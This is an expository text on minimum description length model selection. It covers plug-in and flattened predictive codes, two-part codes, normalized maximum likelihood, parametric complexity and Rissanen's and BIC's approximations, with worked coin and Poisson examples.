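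The normal model with variance 1 shows where the ratio comes from. Let the data have mean $\mu^*$ and variance $\sigma^2$. After $i$ outcomes the estimate $\hat\mu_i$ is their average, and its expected squared distance from $\mu^*$ is $\sigma^2/i$. The next outcome is independent of this error. Predicting it with mean $\hat\mu_i$ instead of $\mu^*$ therefore costs an extra

$$\frac12 E(\hat\mu_i - \mu^*)^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2i}$$

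nats on average. Adding these costs for $i = 1, \dots, n-1$ gives $\sigma^2/2$ times the sum $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1{n-1}$, which grows like $\ln n$. If the data have variance 1, as the model assumes, the leading term at $n = 1000$ is $\frac12\ln 1000$, or 3.5 nats. If they have variance 4, it is $2\ln 1000$, or 13.8 nats. A Bayes mixture still has a leading term of 3.5 nats, and so does NML once the statistician limits the range of the mean to make the Shtarkov sum finite.

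For other exponential families, a small error in the estimated mean increases the expected loss by approximately the squared error divided by twice the variance of $M^*$, which is the variance that the model assumes. The variance of the data determines how large the errors are. Most of the full proof deals with the remainder in this approximation. For all the families that Grünwald and de Rooij checked, this requires the data to have a finite fourth moment.

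The ratio can also be less than 1. In one of Grünwald and de Rooij's examples, the model is the Poisson family and every outcome is 4. The estimate is exactly right from the second outcome on, so the total excess does not grow after the first. On such data the plug-in distribution gives a shorter code than NML once $n$ is large enough. The plug-in distribution can therefore compress data better or worse than NML when the model is wrong.

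The ratio distorts model selection whether it is above or below 1, even if one of the candidate models is true. At a mean of 8, a Poisson distribution has a variance of 8 and a geometric distribution has a variance of 72. The Poisson model's plug-in excess therefore grows as $4.5\ln n$ on geometric data, nine times its usual rate, while the geometric model's excess grows as only about $0.06\ln n$ on Poisson data, a ninth of the usual rate. The true model's excess grows as $0.5\ln n$ in each case, so the comparison is biased toward the geometric model whichever model is true. With NML or Bayes mixtures, the leading terms are equal and cancel.

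The size of the effect depends on how else the models differ. In the normal example, the plug-in distribution needs about 10 nats more than a mixture to encode 1000 outcomes, but the wrong variance alone adds about 807 nats for every representative of the model, compared with the true distribution. The extra 10 nats will rarely matter if a competing model has the right variance, but they can decide the outcome if the competitors fit about equally well, which is common in small samples. De Rooij also notes that if the data are independent draws from a member of one of the candidate models, the probability that the plug-in criterion chooses wrongly goes to zero as data accumulate. With finitely many models, none nested in another, this probability falls exponentially fast. The method then needs more data than its rivals to reach the same reliability.

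### Why a better estimator does not help

Grünwald and Kotłowski (2010), in *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates*, proved that no estimator can avoid the excess as long as each prediction has to be a member of the model. The maximum likelihood estimate follows the observed average closely, but replacing it with an estimator that reacts less to noisy data would not solve the problem under this restriction.

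Their theorem considers two one-parameter exponential families with the same statistic $X$ and the same range of means. One is the statistician's model, with members $M_\mu$. The other, with members $P_\mu$, contains the distribution that generates the data. Let the statistician use any rule at all for turning earlier outcomes into an estimate. For almost every true mean $\mu^*$, the excess code length divided by $\frac12\ln n$ is, in the limit, at least

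$$\frac{\operatorname{var}_{P_{\mu^*}}X}{\operatorname{var}_{M_{\mu^*}}X}.$$

"Almost every" means that the exceptions form a set of total length zero. The theorem has to allow for exceptions because a rule that always estimates a mean of 4 is perfect if the true mean is 4, though it does badly at every other mean.

The proof takes the statistician's estimates and inserts them into the other family. Wherever she predicts with $M_{\bar\mu_i}$, an imaginary forecaster predicts with $P_{\bar\mu_i}$, using the same estimated mean $\bar\mu_i$. The model of this forecaster is correct. Rissanen had shown in 1986 that even with a correct model, no distribution over sequences can keep its excess below $\frac12\ln n$ in the limit, except for a set of parameter values of total length zero. For small errors, the forecaster's excess is approximately

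$$\sum_i \frac{E(\bar\mu_i - \mu^*)^2}{2\operatorname{var}_{P_{\mu^*}}X}.$$

The total expected squared error of the estimates must therefore grow at least as fast as $\operatorname{var}_{P_{\mu^*}}X \cdot \ln n$. The statistician makes the same errors, but under her model the squared errors are divided by twice the model's variance. Her excess is therefore at least $\frac{1}{2}\ln n$ times the ratio of the data's variance to the model's variance.

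Applying this to a given model requires a second family with a larger variance at every mean. Grünwald and Kotłowski found one for each of the commonly used families except the Bernoulli model. If the outcomes can be any real number, a normal family with a large enough variance works. If they lie between two limits, a family that puts all the probability on the two end points has the largest possible variance for each mean.

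The Bernoulli model avoids this problem because its only outcomes are the two end points. Any distribution on heads and tails is a coin with some bias, and the bias fixes the variance. Independent tosses from a single distribution therefore always come from a member of the model, and the ratio is always 1. For the same reason, the problem doesn't appear in the standard teaching example, the coin. The add-half rule is a plug-in method that behaves well on coin tosses, but this good behavior does not carry over to counts or measurements.

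### Predictions just outside the model

A forecaster can predict with a distribution that is not in the model. A Bayes mixture usually does this, because it averages the predictions of the model's members, and the average is usually not a member itself. For the normal model with variance 1 and a very spread-out prior, the mixture predicts the next outcome with a normal distribution centered on the average $\hat\mu_i$ of the first $i$ outcomes, with variance $1 + 1/i$ instead of 1. The extra $1/i$ accounts for the uncertainty in the estimate.

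This small widening is enough to remove the variance ratio. The expected squared distance between the next outcome and $\hat\mu_i$ is $\sigma^2(1 + 1/i)$. Dividing it by twice the widened variance leaves $\sigma^2/2$, exactly the expected cost under the closest member. The only remaining excess comes from the wider distribution's lower peak, which costs $\frac12\ln(1 + 1/i)$ nats. From the second outcome to the last, these costs total

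$$\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac12\ln\frac{i+1}{i} = \frac12\ln n,$$

whatever the variance of the data. At $n = 1000$ the excess is 3.5 nats for data of variance 4, where the plug-in distribution had 13.8.

Computing a mixture's predictions is harder for many other models. Grünwald and Kotłowski therefore looked for a correction that one can apply directly to the estimate. They multiply the probability that the estimated member gives to the next outcome $x$ by a simple factor:

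$$M_{\hat\mu_n}(x)\cdot\frac{1 + \dfrac{1}{2n}\,\dfrac{(x-\hat\mu_n)^2}{\operatorname{var}_{M_{\hat\mu_n}}X}}{1 + \dfrac{1}{2n}}.$$

The factor is above 1 for outcomes more than one standard deviation from the estimated mean and below 1 for those closer to it. It moves a little probability from the center to the tails, and moves less as $n$ grows. The total probability is still 1, because the squared distance from the estimated mean divided by the variance averages exactly 1 under the estimated distribution. This is called the "slightly squashed" estimator, and later work calls it "flattened".

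On average, the denominator adds about $1/(2n)$ nats to the code length of each outcome, and the numerator subtracts about $1/(2n)$ times the variance ratio. Over the whole sequence, the denominator adds $\frac12\ln n$ and the numerator cancels the plug-in distribution's leading term, leaving $\frac12\ln n$. The correction also removes the plug-in distribution's advantage where the ratio is less than 1. For example, if every outcome is 4, the excess of the flattened Poisson predictions grows as $\frac12\ln n$, while the excess of the plain ones does not grow.

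This theorem is about averages over independent data. *Following the Flattened Leader* (Kotłowski, Grünwald and de Rooij, COLT 2010) extends it to individual sequences and to exponential families with $k$ parameters. If the outcomes are bounded and the estimates stay away from the edge of the parameter space, the regret of the flattened predictions is $(k/2)\ln n$ plus a bounded remainder on every sequence. The minimax regret over that part of the parameter space grows at the same rate. For unbounded outcomes, the paper proves that the same rate holds with probability one if the data are independent draws from a distribution whose first four moments exist.

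For coin tosses, flattening also avoids giving zero probability to an unseen outcome, without adding imaginary outcomes. After one head, the raw estimate puts all its probability on heads, and the correction moves a third of it to tails. The flattened rule's regret is highest on sequences of only heads or only tails, where it approaches $\frac12\ln n + 0.81$ nats. The add-half rule does slightly better, with 0.57 in place of 0.81. Since the add-half rule already works for coins, flattening is mainly useful in models where plain plug-in predictions fail.

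Kotłowski and colleagues tested the method by simulating the choice between the Poisson and geometric models. They drew samples of up to 30 outcomes from a Poisson or a geometric distribution with the same mean, and used a million trials to estimate how often each criterion chose the wrong model. They compared the maximized likelihood, a Bayes mixture with the Jeffreys prior, the plain plug-in distribution and the flattened one. The baseline was an ideal criterion that used the true mean.

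The plain plug-in distribution favored the geometric model, as the variance ratio predicts, and this bias grew with the sample size. Its error rate on Poisson data therefore fell much more slowly than the baseline's. The maximized likelihood instead favored the Poisson model, giving it at least 0.4 nats more evidence on average than the baseline did. Because both models have one parameter, penalties that depend only on the number of parameters would cancel and could not correct this bias.

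Flattening removed most of the plug-in distribution's bias on Poisson data, and the error rate then fell at close to the baseline's pace. But on geometric data, a bias toward the geometric model remained and grew with the sample size, though more slowly than before. With a mean of 16, the error rate also fell somewhat more slowly than it did for the Bayes mixture or the maximized likelihood. Kotłowski and colleagues suggest that the bounded remainder, which their theorem leaves unspecified, may be responsible. This is plausible for samples of 20 or 30, because $\frac12\ln 30$ is only 1.7 nats and a constant of similar size can affect the choice. They found the Bayes mixture "clearly somewhat more reliable" and recommend flattened predictions mainly for models in which the mixture takes too long to compute.

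## How does this become a rule for choosing between models?

Once each model has a single representative, the minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the model whose representative gives the observed data the shortest code length. Barron and colleagues state the principle in this general form, without specifying the representative. It could be a Bayes mixture, a plug-in distribution or NML, though Rissanen began with the two-part code.

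### Two-part codes

In a two-part code, the sender spends $L(H)$ bits on naming a member $H$ of one of the candidate models and $L(D \mid H)$ bits on describing the data $D$ with its help. MDL picks the member with the smallest total,

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

and selects the smallest model that contains it. With polynomials, for instance, the first part lists the coefficients and the second lists how far each point lies from the curve. A higher degree lengthens the first part and usually shortens the second.

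There is little freedom in choosing the second part, $L(D \mid H)$, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that $H$ gives to the data. Grünwald explains that any other code length would correspond to a different distribution, $H'$. On a long sequence generated by $H'$, the code labelled $H$ would be the shortest, so the method would select $H$ although $H'$ is true.

The first part is harder, because a coefficient or a bias can take any value in a continuous range and the sender has to round it. After $n$ tosses of a coin, the observed frequency of heads is one of $n+1$ fractions, so the sender could state it exactly in $\log_2(n+1)$ bits. Grünwald shows that this is more precision than the data justify. Spacing the listed values at intervals of order $1/\sqrt n$ gives a shorter total message than spacing them $1/n$ apart.

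To see why, let the listed biases lie a distance $d$ apart. There are about $1/d$ of them, so naming one takes $\ln(1/d)$ nats. The nearest one may be as far as $d/2$ from the best-fitting bias $\hat\theta$. Near its peak the log likelihood is roughly a parabola, and the rounding then lengthens the second part by about $nd^2/(8\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta))$ nats. The cost of not knowing the bias is therefore at most about

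$$\ln\frac1d + \frac{n d^2}{8\,\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}.$$

This is smallest when $d = 2\sqrt{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)/n}$, which is twice the standard error of the observed frequency. At that spacing, rounding adds at most half a nat, however large $n$ is. Halving the spacing would shorten the second part by at most 0.375 nats but lengthen the first by 0.69 nats. *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Model Selection in Spectropolarimetry*, which applies MDL to measurements of polarized light, likewise says that it makes no sense to state an estimate more precisely than its standard error.

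For 1000 tosses with about half heads, stating the exact frequency of heads takes 9.97 bits. Rounding it to the nearest of 32 evenly spaced biases reduces this to 5 bits and lengthens the encoding of the tosses by at most 0.7 bits.

The best spacing depends on the bias. For 1000 tosses it is 0.032 near a bias of 0.5 but 0.014 near 0.05, where a small change in the bias matters more. *Minimum Encoding Approaches for Predictive Modeling* (2013) therefore lets the precision vary with the parameter value. It balances the same two terms as above, but replaces $n/(\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta))$ with the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood falls from its peak. It then gives all the listed values codewords of equal length, because this makes the longest codeword as short as possible.

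### What was arbitrary

Even with a theory of rounding, a statistician must still choose a code for the parameters. Grünwald reports that for a wide variety of models, including Markov chains, any code works in the long run if it stays the same for all sample sizes. If a distribution with a finite codeword generated the data, the two-part method will eventually select it. But how much data this takes depends on the code, and the guarantee is of little help with a small sample.

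With ten coin tosses, the choice of code can decide which model is selected. Suppose one statistician describes the unknown bias with the list 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and another uses a list with only 0.3 and 0.7. Two-part MDL permits both lists, and both are fixed before the first toss. If eight tosses are heads, the unknown-bias model needs 10.39 bits with the first list, so the first statistician chooses the fair coin, which needs 10 bits. With the second list, the unknown-bias model needs only 8.59 bits, so the second statistician chooses it over the fair coin.

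In his early papers, Rissanen looked for a principled choice by minimizing the worst-case total length, but Grünwald describes the required rounding as cumbersome and not always feasible. The difficulty grows with the number of parameters. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* points out that a two-part code for a neural network would require choosing a precision for every weight, and that this choice affects the balance between the two parts.

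Two-part codes also waste codewords, as the nine-bias code did on two tosses, even when the first part states the exact maximum likelihood estimate. *Renormalized Normalized Maximum Likelihood and Three-Part Code Criteria For Learning Gaussian Networks* (2018) explains that only data sets with that estimate then remain possible, yet the second part still reserves codewords for all the others. Suppose the first part states the exact frequency of heads in ten tosses, which takes $\log_2 11$, or 3.46 bits. A receiver who decodes 0.7 knows that there were seven heads. Only 120 sequences have seven heads, so identifying one takes 6.91 bits, whereas the code for a bias of 0.7 takes 8.81. Removing the waste shortens the description from 12.27 bits to 10.37.

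Even then, the statistician must choose the lengths of the codewords for the eleven possible frequencies. Equal lengths, which seem natural, give a regret of 1.44 bits when five tosses are heads and 3.46 bits when all ten are. Barron and colleagues show that the NML code length also divides into a part for the frequency and a part for the sequence given the frequency. For seven heads, the second part is again 6.91 bits, but the first part now uses probabilities that follow from the model. NML gives seven heads a probability of 0.057, which corresponds to 4.13 bits, and ten heads a probability of 0.215, which corresponds to 2.22 bits. The NML probabilities are the only ones that add up to 1 and give every sequence the same regret, so the statistician doesn't have to draw up a list or choose a precision.

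### The NML score

When NML represents the model, the code length of the observed data is their *stochastic complexity*:

$$-\log p_{\text{NML}}(x^n) = -\log m(x^n) + \log C_n.$$

The first term measures how badly the model's best-fitting member fits the data, and the second is the parametric complexity. MDL selects the model with the smallest sum of the two. A larger model is therefore selected over a smaller one only if it improves the fit by more than it increases the complexity.

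For ten tosses, the fair coin has a parametric complexity of zero, and every sequence costs 10 bits. The unknown-bias model has a Shtarkov sum of 4.66, so its parametric complexity is 2.22 bits. If $k$ of the tosses are heads, its score is

$$10\,H(k/10) + 2.22 \text{ bits}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a toss with bias $p$. Seven heads cost 8.81 + 2.22 = 11.03 bits, so MDL selects the fair coin. Eight heads cost 7.22 + 2.22 = 9.44 bits, and MDL selects the unknown bias. By symmetry, it also selects the unknown bias when there are two heads or fewer.

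Grünwald measures confidence in the decision by the difference between the two code lengths. In this example, confidence is low for both decisions. With seven heads, the difference is 1.03 bits, so the fair coin gives the data about twice the probability that NML does. With eight heads, the difference is 0.56 bits in favor of the unknown bias, a probability ratio of about 1.5.

In 11 percent of sets of ten tosses, a fair coin gives a result that favors the unknown-bias model. If the models were compared by maximized likelihood alone, the unknown-bias model would win about three quarters of the time. However, the rule also selects the fair-coin model in 62 percent of such sets when the coin has a bias of 0.7. Seven heads in ten tosses favor the fair-coin model, but 70 heads in 100 tosses favor the unknown-bias model, which encodes them in 91.9 bits, compared with 100 for the fair-coin model.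 Grünwald therefore defends the preference for simple models in small samples as a strategy and denies that it rests on a belief that simple models are more likely to be true.

The table compares NML with the two lists and with the add-half rule. It gives the code length of one particular sequence, in bits.

| Heads in ten tosses | Fair coin | Biases 0.3 and 0.7 | Biases 0.1 to 0.9 | Add-half rule | NML |
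|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 12.26 | 13.17 | 12.02 | 12.22 |
| 7 | 10 | 9.81 | 11.98 | 10.84 | 11.03 |
| 8 | 10 | 8.59 | 10.39 | 9.26 | 9.44 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.15 | 4.69 | 2.50 | 2.22 |

The two-bias list needs fewer bits than NML on seven and eight heads because one of its biases happens to be close to those frequencies. On ten heads it needs almost 4 bits more than NML.

### Many models

Comparing NML code lengths alone can fail badly when there are many models to choose from instead of two. Grünwald's example is an infinite collection of models, each containing a single Markov chain. A model with one member has no parametric complexity, so the chain that gives the observed sequence a probability of 1 has the shortest NML code length. Choosing the model with the shortest code length therefore overfits, even though NML prevents overfitting within each model.

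The remedy is to describe the choice of model as well. If $\pi(\gamma)$ is the probability assigned in advance to model $\gamma$, and $\bar p_\gamma$ is the model's representative, Grünwald and Roos select the model that minimizes

$$-\log \pi(\gamma) - \log \bar p_\gamma(x^n).$$

For a small number of models, $\pi$ is uniform. The first term is then the same for every model and doesn't affect the choice, which is why it could be left out of the coin example. No uniform distribution exists over infinitely many models, so Grünwald uses a code for whole numbers that takes $2\log_2 k + 1$ bits for the number $k$. The eighth model takes 7 bits and the thousandth about 21. When model $k$ is the set of all Markov chains of order $k$, the first term is usually negligible compared with the parametric complexity.

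It matters more in the selection of variables for a regression. With $m$ candidate variables there are $2^m$ possible subsets, each of which defines a model. Grünwald and Roos first describe how many variables the subset contains, a number from 0 to $m$, and then say which subset of that size it is. For a subset of $k$ variables this takes

$$\log_2(m+1) + \log_2\binom{m}{k} \text{ bits}.$$

With 20 candidate variables, the code uses 4.4 bits for the empty subset, 12.0 for a pair and 21.9 for a subset of ten, while a uniform code uses 20 bits for every subset. With 1000 candidates, a subset of five needs 53 bits, compared with 1000 under a uniform code. The code therefore favors small subsets. Grünwald and Roos justify this by the hope that a few variables will predict reasonably well, which does not require believing that only a few variables matter.

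The full set of 20 variables takes only 4.4 bits to index, because there is only one such set, so the index code alone does not penalize size. The penalty for the set's 20 coefficients is part of the code length under the model's representative.

The complete procedure is a hybrid that first names the model explicitly, because the statistician wants to learn the model, and then describes the data without naming a parameter value. The choice of $\pi$ is still somewhat arbitrary. Grünwald advises treating all the models as equally as possible, which leaves room for disagreement when the collection is large.

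### Two-part codes as a special case

The two-part code turns out to be an approximation to a more general form of NML. Grünwald and Roos attach a nonnegative weight $v(\theta)$, called a luckiness function, to each parameter value and define

$$p_v(x^n) = \frac{\max_\theta\, p_\theta(x^n)\,v(\theta)}{\sum_{y^n} \max_\theta\, p_\theta(y^n)\,v(\theta)}.$$

With equal weights this is ordinary NML. Suppose instead that the parameter values come from a list and that the weights are the probabilities corresponding to their codewords, $v(\theta) = 2^{-L(\theta)}$. The code length of the numerator is then

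$$\min_\theta\,\left[L(\theta) - \log_2 p_\theta(x^n)\right],$$

which is exactly the two-part code length. The denominator is at most 1, because the largest term in a collection cannot exceed the sum of the terms, and the sum over all parameter values and data sets is at most 1. A two-part code in effect treats the denominator as if it were equal to 1.

For the list of nine biases and ten tosses, the denominator is 0.37. Dividing by it shortens every description by 1.42 bits. Describing eight heads then takes 8.97 bits instead of 10.39, so the rule now selects the nine-bias model instead of the fair coin. The correction differs from model to model, so leaving it out can bias a comparison. The corresponding denominator in the code for the model index is the same for all models and cannot affect the choice. Grünwald and Roos therefore use an ordinary code for the index but not for the parameters.

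Grünwald and Roos credit the discovery of this relationship to Grünwald and Mehta (2017), who developed a measure of complexity that generalizes the one in NML in *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian–Rademacher–Shtarkov–MDL Complexity*. According to Grünwald and Roos, the paper's convergence results show no inherent advantage for estimates from codes based on a list of parameter values, although some MDL researchers had believed there was one. The weights need not come from a code for the parameters. For example, the lasso, a regression method that penalizes the total absolute size of the coefficients, fits the same scheme with weights that decrease exponentially as that total grows.

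### What the minimax argument adds

MDL requires a universal distribution for each model, and NML is only one such distribution. Under an informal test given by Grünwald and Roos, a distribution qualifies if it never gives a data set a far smaller probability than NML does. The two-bias list fails this test as the number of tosses grows, because its probability for a run of heads is multiplied by 0.7 with each toss, while NML's shrinks much more slowly. The add-half rule passes, and so does a list whose spacing is made suitably finer as $n$ increases. The test excludes some of the arbitrary codes but leaves many others.

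The minimax argument selects NML from the remaining candidates. NML has equal regret on every data set and doesn't depend on any prior or parameterization, which Cueva cites in its favor. These are good reasons to make it the standard representative, though the choice often makes little practical difference. On ten tosses, NML and the add-half rule select the same model for every possible number of heads. Grünwald reports that for well-behaved models, the worst-case regret of the best two-part codes exceeds NML's by an amount that does not grow with $n$. For a coin, spacing the parameter values two standard errors apart gives an excess of about one bit. He complains that people often use much cruder codes.

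Shtar'kov's theorem concerns one model at a time, so it does not show that comparing two models' NML code lengths minimizes the chance of choosing the wrong one.

Nor does a preference for the worst case lead to NML by itself, as a recent extension of minimum message length makes clear. In the strict version of that method, the statistician divides the possible data sets into groups, assigns one parameter value to each group, and chooses the arrangement with the shortest *expected* two-part code length under a prior. Makalic and Schmidt (2026), in *Entropic Strict Minimum Message Length and Its Connections to PAC-Bayes and NML*, replace the expected length with

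$$\frac1\tau \log E\left[e^{\tau \Lambda(X^n)}\right],$$

where $\Lambda$ is the two-part code length, in nats, and $\tau > 0$ sets how heavily long descriptions count. Suppose, to use bits and powers of 2 instead, that a code takes 4 bits with probability 0.9 and 12 bits with probability 0.1. The average is 4.8 bits. The new criterion gives 8.7 for $\tau = 1$ and 11.7 for $\tau = 10$, and it approaches 12 as $\tau$ increases.

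Makalic and Schmidt prove that the criterion tends to the expected code length as $\tau$ goes to zero and to the largest code length as $\tau$ goes to infinity. To get NML from the second limit, they also have to measure regret instead of code length and allow every distribution over the data instead of only two-part codes. The switch to regret is essential. Among all distributions over ten tosses, the fair coin has the smallest worst-case code length, but it takes 10 bits for every sequence and so compresses none of them. Its regret relative to the unknown-bias model reaches 10 bits on ten heads.

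## What does the complexity penalty measure, and how is it computed?

For ten tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the penalty is 2.22 bits, the base-2 logarithm of a Shtarkov sum of 4.66. The sum is roughly the number of biases we can tell apart with ten tosses. It is easiest to see why the sum acts as a count in a model with finitely many members.

### Counting distributions that the data can tell apart

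Suppose a model has $M$ members, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$. Grünwald sorts the possible data sets by the member that fits them best. The data sets that $\theta_j$ fits best contribute to the Shtarkov sum their total probability under $\theta_j$. That total is 1 minus the probability that data from $\theta_j$ look more like data from some other member. Adding up over all members gives

$$C_n = M - \sum_{j=1}^{M} P_{\theta_j}(\hat\theta \ne \theta_j).$$

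The Shtarkov sum is therefore the number of distributions in the model minus the sum of the probabilities of mistaking each one for another. So a single distribution has a complexity of 0, and $M$ distributions that never produce the same data have a complexity of $\log M$.

Most models lie between these extremes. For example, a model might contain just two coins, with biases of 0.3 and 0.7. After one toss, each coin has a 0.3 probability of producing a result that is more likely under the other, so the sum is $2 - 0.6 = 1.4$ and the complexity is 0.49 bits. After 11 tosses, this probability falls to 0.078, the sum is 1.84 and the complexity is 0.88 bits. With more tosses, the complexity approaches 1 bit, the logarithm of two.

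For ten tosses, the sum is 3.36 when the model contains only the nine biases 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. Allowing every bias from 0 to 1 adds infinitely many distributions but raises the sum only to 4.66, because a coin with a bias of 0.45 produces much the same sequences as one with a bias of 0.4 or 0.5. As the number of tosses grows, the nine-bias model's complexity stays below $\log_2 9$ bits, but the full model's grows without limit because longer sequences make it possible to distinguish biases that are closer together.

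### Rissanen's approximation

In 1996 Rissanen found how fast the complexity grows for a model with $k$ continuous parameters. In nats, it is

$$\ln C_n = \frac{k}{2}\ln\frac{n}{2\pi} + \ln\int\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}\,d\theta + o(1),$$

where $o(1)$ is a remainder that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The *Fisher information* $I(\theta)$ measures how sharply the log likelihood curves, on average, for one observation. For independent observations and a single parameter it is

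$$I(\theta) = E_\theta\!\left[-\frac{d^2}{d\theta^2}\ln p_\theta(X)\right].$$

With $k$ parameters, $I(\theta)$ is a $k \times k$ matrix of such second derivatives, and the formula uses its determinant.

For a coin, the negative second derivative is $1/\theta^2$ for heads and $1/(1-\theta)^2$ for tails. Weighting these by their probabilities gives $I(\theta) = 1/(\theta(1-\theta))$. This is 4 for a fair coin and about 101 for a bias of 0.01. A change from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the frequency of heads, while a change from 0.50 to 0.51 is hard to notice. (Grünwald's tutorial misprints the coin's Fisher information as $\theta(1-\theta)$, which makes its constant for the coin's complexity wrong.)

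Both terms of the formula come from the behavior of the maximum likelihood estimate. If we group the data sets by their estimate, the Shtarkov sum adds up, for each possible value, the probability of obtaining that estimate when it is the true parameter value. For seven heads in ten tosses this is the probability that a coin with a bias of 0.7 gives exactly seven heads, or 0.267. In large samples the estimate approximately follows a normal distribution around the true value, with covariance matrix $I(\theta)^{-1}/n$. The height of this normal density at its center is

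$$\left(\frac{n}{2\pi}\right)^{k/2}\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}.$$

Integrating the height over all parameter values and taking the logarithm gives Rissanen's two terms. The first grows with $n$ because the estimate's spread shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ in each of the $k$ parameter directions.

For the coin, the integral is $\int_0^1 d\theta/\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)} = \pi$, so the formula reduces to $\frac12\ln(\pi n/2)$. For ten tosses this is 1.99 bits, about a quarter of a bit below the exact 2.22. Most of the error comes from the all-heads and all-tails sequences, which contribute 2 of the 4.66 in the exact sum. Their estimates are at the ends of the range, where a normal curve does not fit.

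*Model Selection by Normalized Maximum Likelihood* (Myung, Navarro and Pitt, 2006) lists three conditions for the theorem: the estimate must stay some distance from the edge of the parameter space, the Fisher information must be continuous, and the integral must be finite. The third condition excludes a normal distribution with an unrestricted mean. Grünwald and Roos report that Rissanen's proof covered only parameter sets that stay away from the edges, and that Suzuki and Yamanishi removed this restriction in 2018 with a result that also allows luckiness functions. *Higher-order asymptotics for the parametric complexity* (2015) expands the remainder into a series of correction terms.

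### Complexity as a volume

The formula can also be read geometrically, which explains why it counts distributions. Balasubramanian (1997), in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics*, asks how well one can tell from $n$ observations which of two distributions produced them. The smallest achievable probability of a mistake falls exponentially with $n$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Distributions whose divergence is much smaller than $1/n$ are therefore practically indistinguishable. For a small change $\Delta$ in the parameters, the divergence is about $\frac12\Delta^{\mathsf T} I(\theta)\Delta$, so the indistinguishable distributions around $\theta$ fill a small ellipsoid with volume proportional to $n^{-k/2}/\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}$.

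Dividing the parameter space into such ellipsoids gives a number of regions proportional to $n^{k/2}\int\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}\,d\theta$, which grows at the same rate as the Shtarkov sum. The constant of proportionality depends on the probability of error one tolerates, so "can tell apart" has no exact meaning in a continuous model until one sets that tolerance. NML in effect sets it by giving each region a volume of $(2\pi/n)^{k/2}$, measured in units that make the Fisher information equal to 1.

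For the coin, the relabeling $\varphi = 2\arcsin\sqrt\theta$ makes equal steps equally easy to detect, whether they start from a fair coin or from a very biased one. Since $\varphi$ runs from 0 to $\pi$, the model is a line of length $\pi$. With ten tosses, each region is $\sqrt{2\pi/10}$, or 0.79, long, and 3.96 of them fit on the line. Each region spans about 2.5 standard errors, not far from the best spacing of two standard errors in a two-part code.

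Limiting the bias to values between 1/4 and 3/4 leaves a third of the line, which lowers the complexity in the formula by $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, although the model still has one parameter. Myung and colleagues distinguish three influences on complexity: the number of parameters, their range, and the form of the equation that turns parameters into probabilities. Models with the same number of parameters can therefore have different penalties, which some simulation studies exploit.

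### BIC keeps only the growth

Only the first term of Rissanen's formula changes with $n$. Keeping only the part of that term that grows with $n$ leaves a penalty of $\frac{k}{2}\ln n$, which is the penalty in the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC). Gideon Schwarz proposed the BIC in 1978, and statisticians usually double it and write it as $-2\ln m(x^n) + k\ln n$. The table compares the penalties for a coin of unknown bias.

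| Tosses | Shtarkov sum | Exact complexity (bits) | Rissanen's formula (bits) | BIC penalty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.66 | 2.22 | 1.99 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 13.21 | 3.72 | 3.65 | 3.32 |
| 1000 | 40.30 | 5.33 | 5.31 | 4.98 |

The error of Rissanen's formula disappears as the sequence gets longer, while BIC's penalty stays about a third of a bit too low. A constant error of this size rarely matters, since the evidence for the better of two models usually grows with the length of the sequence. But the constant depends on the model, and it can be very large in models with many parameters.

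In *Monte Carlo Estimation of Minimax Regret*, Roos gives an example with Markov chains for sequences of 15,625 letters from a four-letter alphabet. A chain of order 5 has 3072 free parameters, so its BIC penalty is about 21,400 bits, but Roos estimates its true complexity at around 5550 bits. For order 6, the BIC penalty is about 85,600 bits, which is more than the Shtarkov complexity of any model of these data can be. The Shtarkov sum cannot exceed the number of possible sequences, so the complexity cannot exceed 31,250 bits, the length of a sequence written with two bits per letter.

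### When the approximation misleads

Rissanen's full formula can also fail badly in samples of ordinary size. Navarro (2004), in *A Note on the Applied Use of MDL Approximations*, found a case in research on forgetting, where participants try to recall a studied list of words after various delays. In the exponential model, the probability of recall after time $t$ is $ae^{-bt}$. A rival model uses $ae^{-bt^w}$, where $w$ lies between 0 and 1. Setting $w = 1$ gives the exponential model, so the three-parameter model contains the two-parameter one and cannot have a smaller Shtarkov sum.

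The approximation reverses this ranking. For eight measurement times, Navarro estimated the integral in the formula as 8.08 for the exponential model and 0.443 for the larger one. With 100 observations, this gives approximate Shtarkov sums of 129 and 28. The larger model gets the larger penalty only when there are at least 2096 observations, and none of the 77 data sets in Navarro's project had that many. With fewer observations, the larger model gets the smaller penalty and fits at least as well as the exponential model, so the approximate criterion selects it regardless of the data. Exact NML does not have this problem at any sample size.

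The parameter $w$ changes the predictions so little that the larger model is geometrically a very thin sheet in three dimensions. The regions of indistinguishable distributions are thicker than the sheet and stick out on both sides, but the formula treats them as if they lay inside it. Navarro recommends checking that the volume of one region, $(2\pi/n)^{k/2}$, is smaller than the volume of the model, which amounts to checking that the approximate complexity is positive, as a real complexity must be. This check is too weak to detect the reversal, because the larger model passes it whenever there are at least 11 observations.

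For nested models, a direct comparison of the two approximations is more informative. If the smaller model has $k_1$ parameters and an integral of $V_1$, and the larger has $k_2$ and $V_2$, the formula puts them in the right order only when

$$n > 2\pi\left(\frac{V_1}{V_2}\right)^{2/(k_2-k_1)}.$$

Navarro's rounded integrals give a sample-size threshold of about 2095. Heck, Moshagen and Erdfelder (2014), in *Model selection by minimum description length*, also propose minimum sample sizes for using the approximation. Meeting such a minimum does not guarantee that the penalties are accurate.

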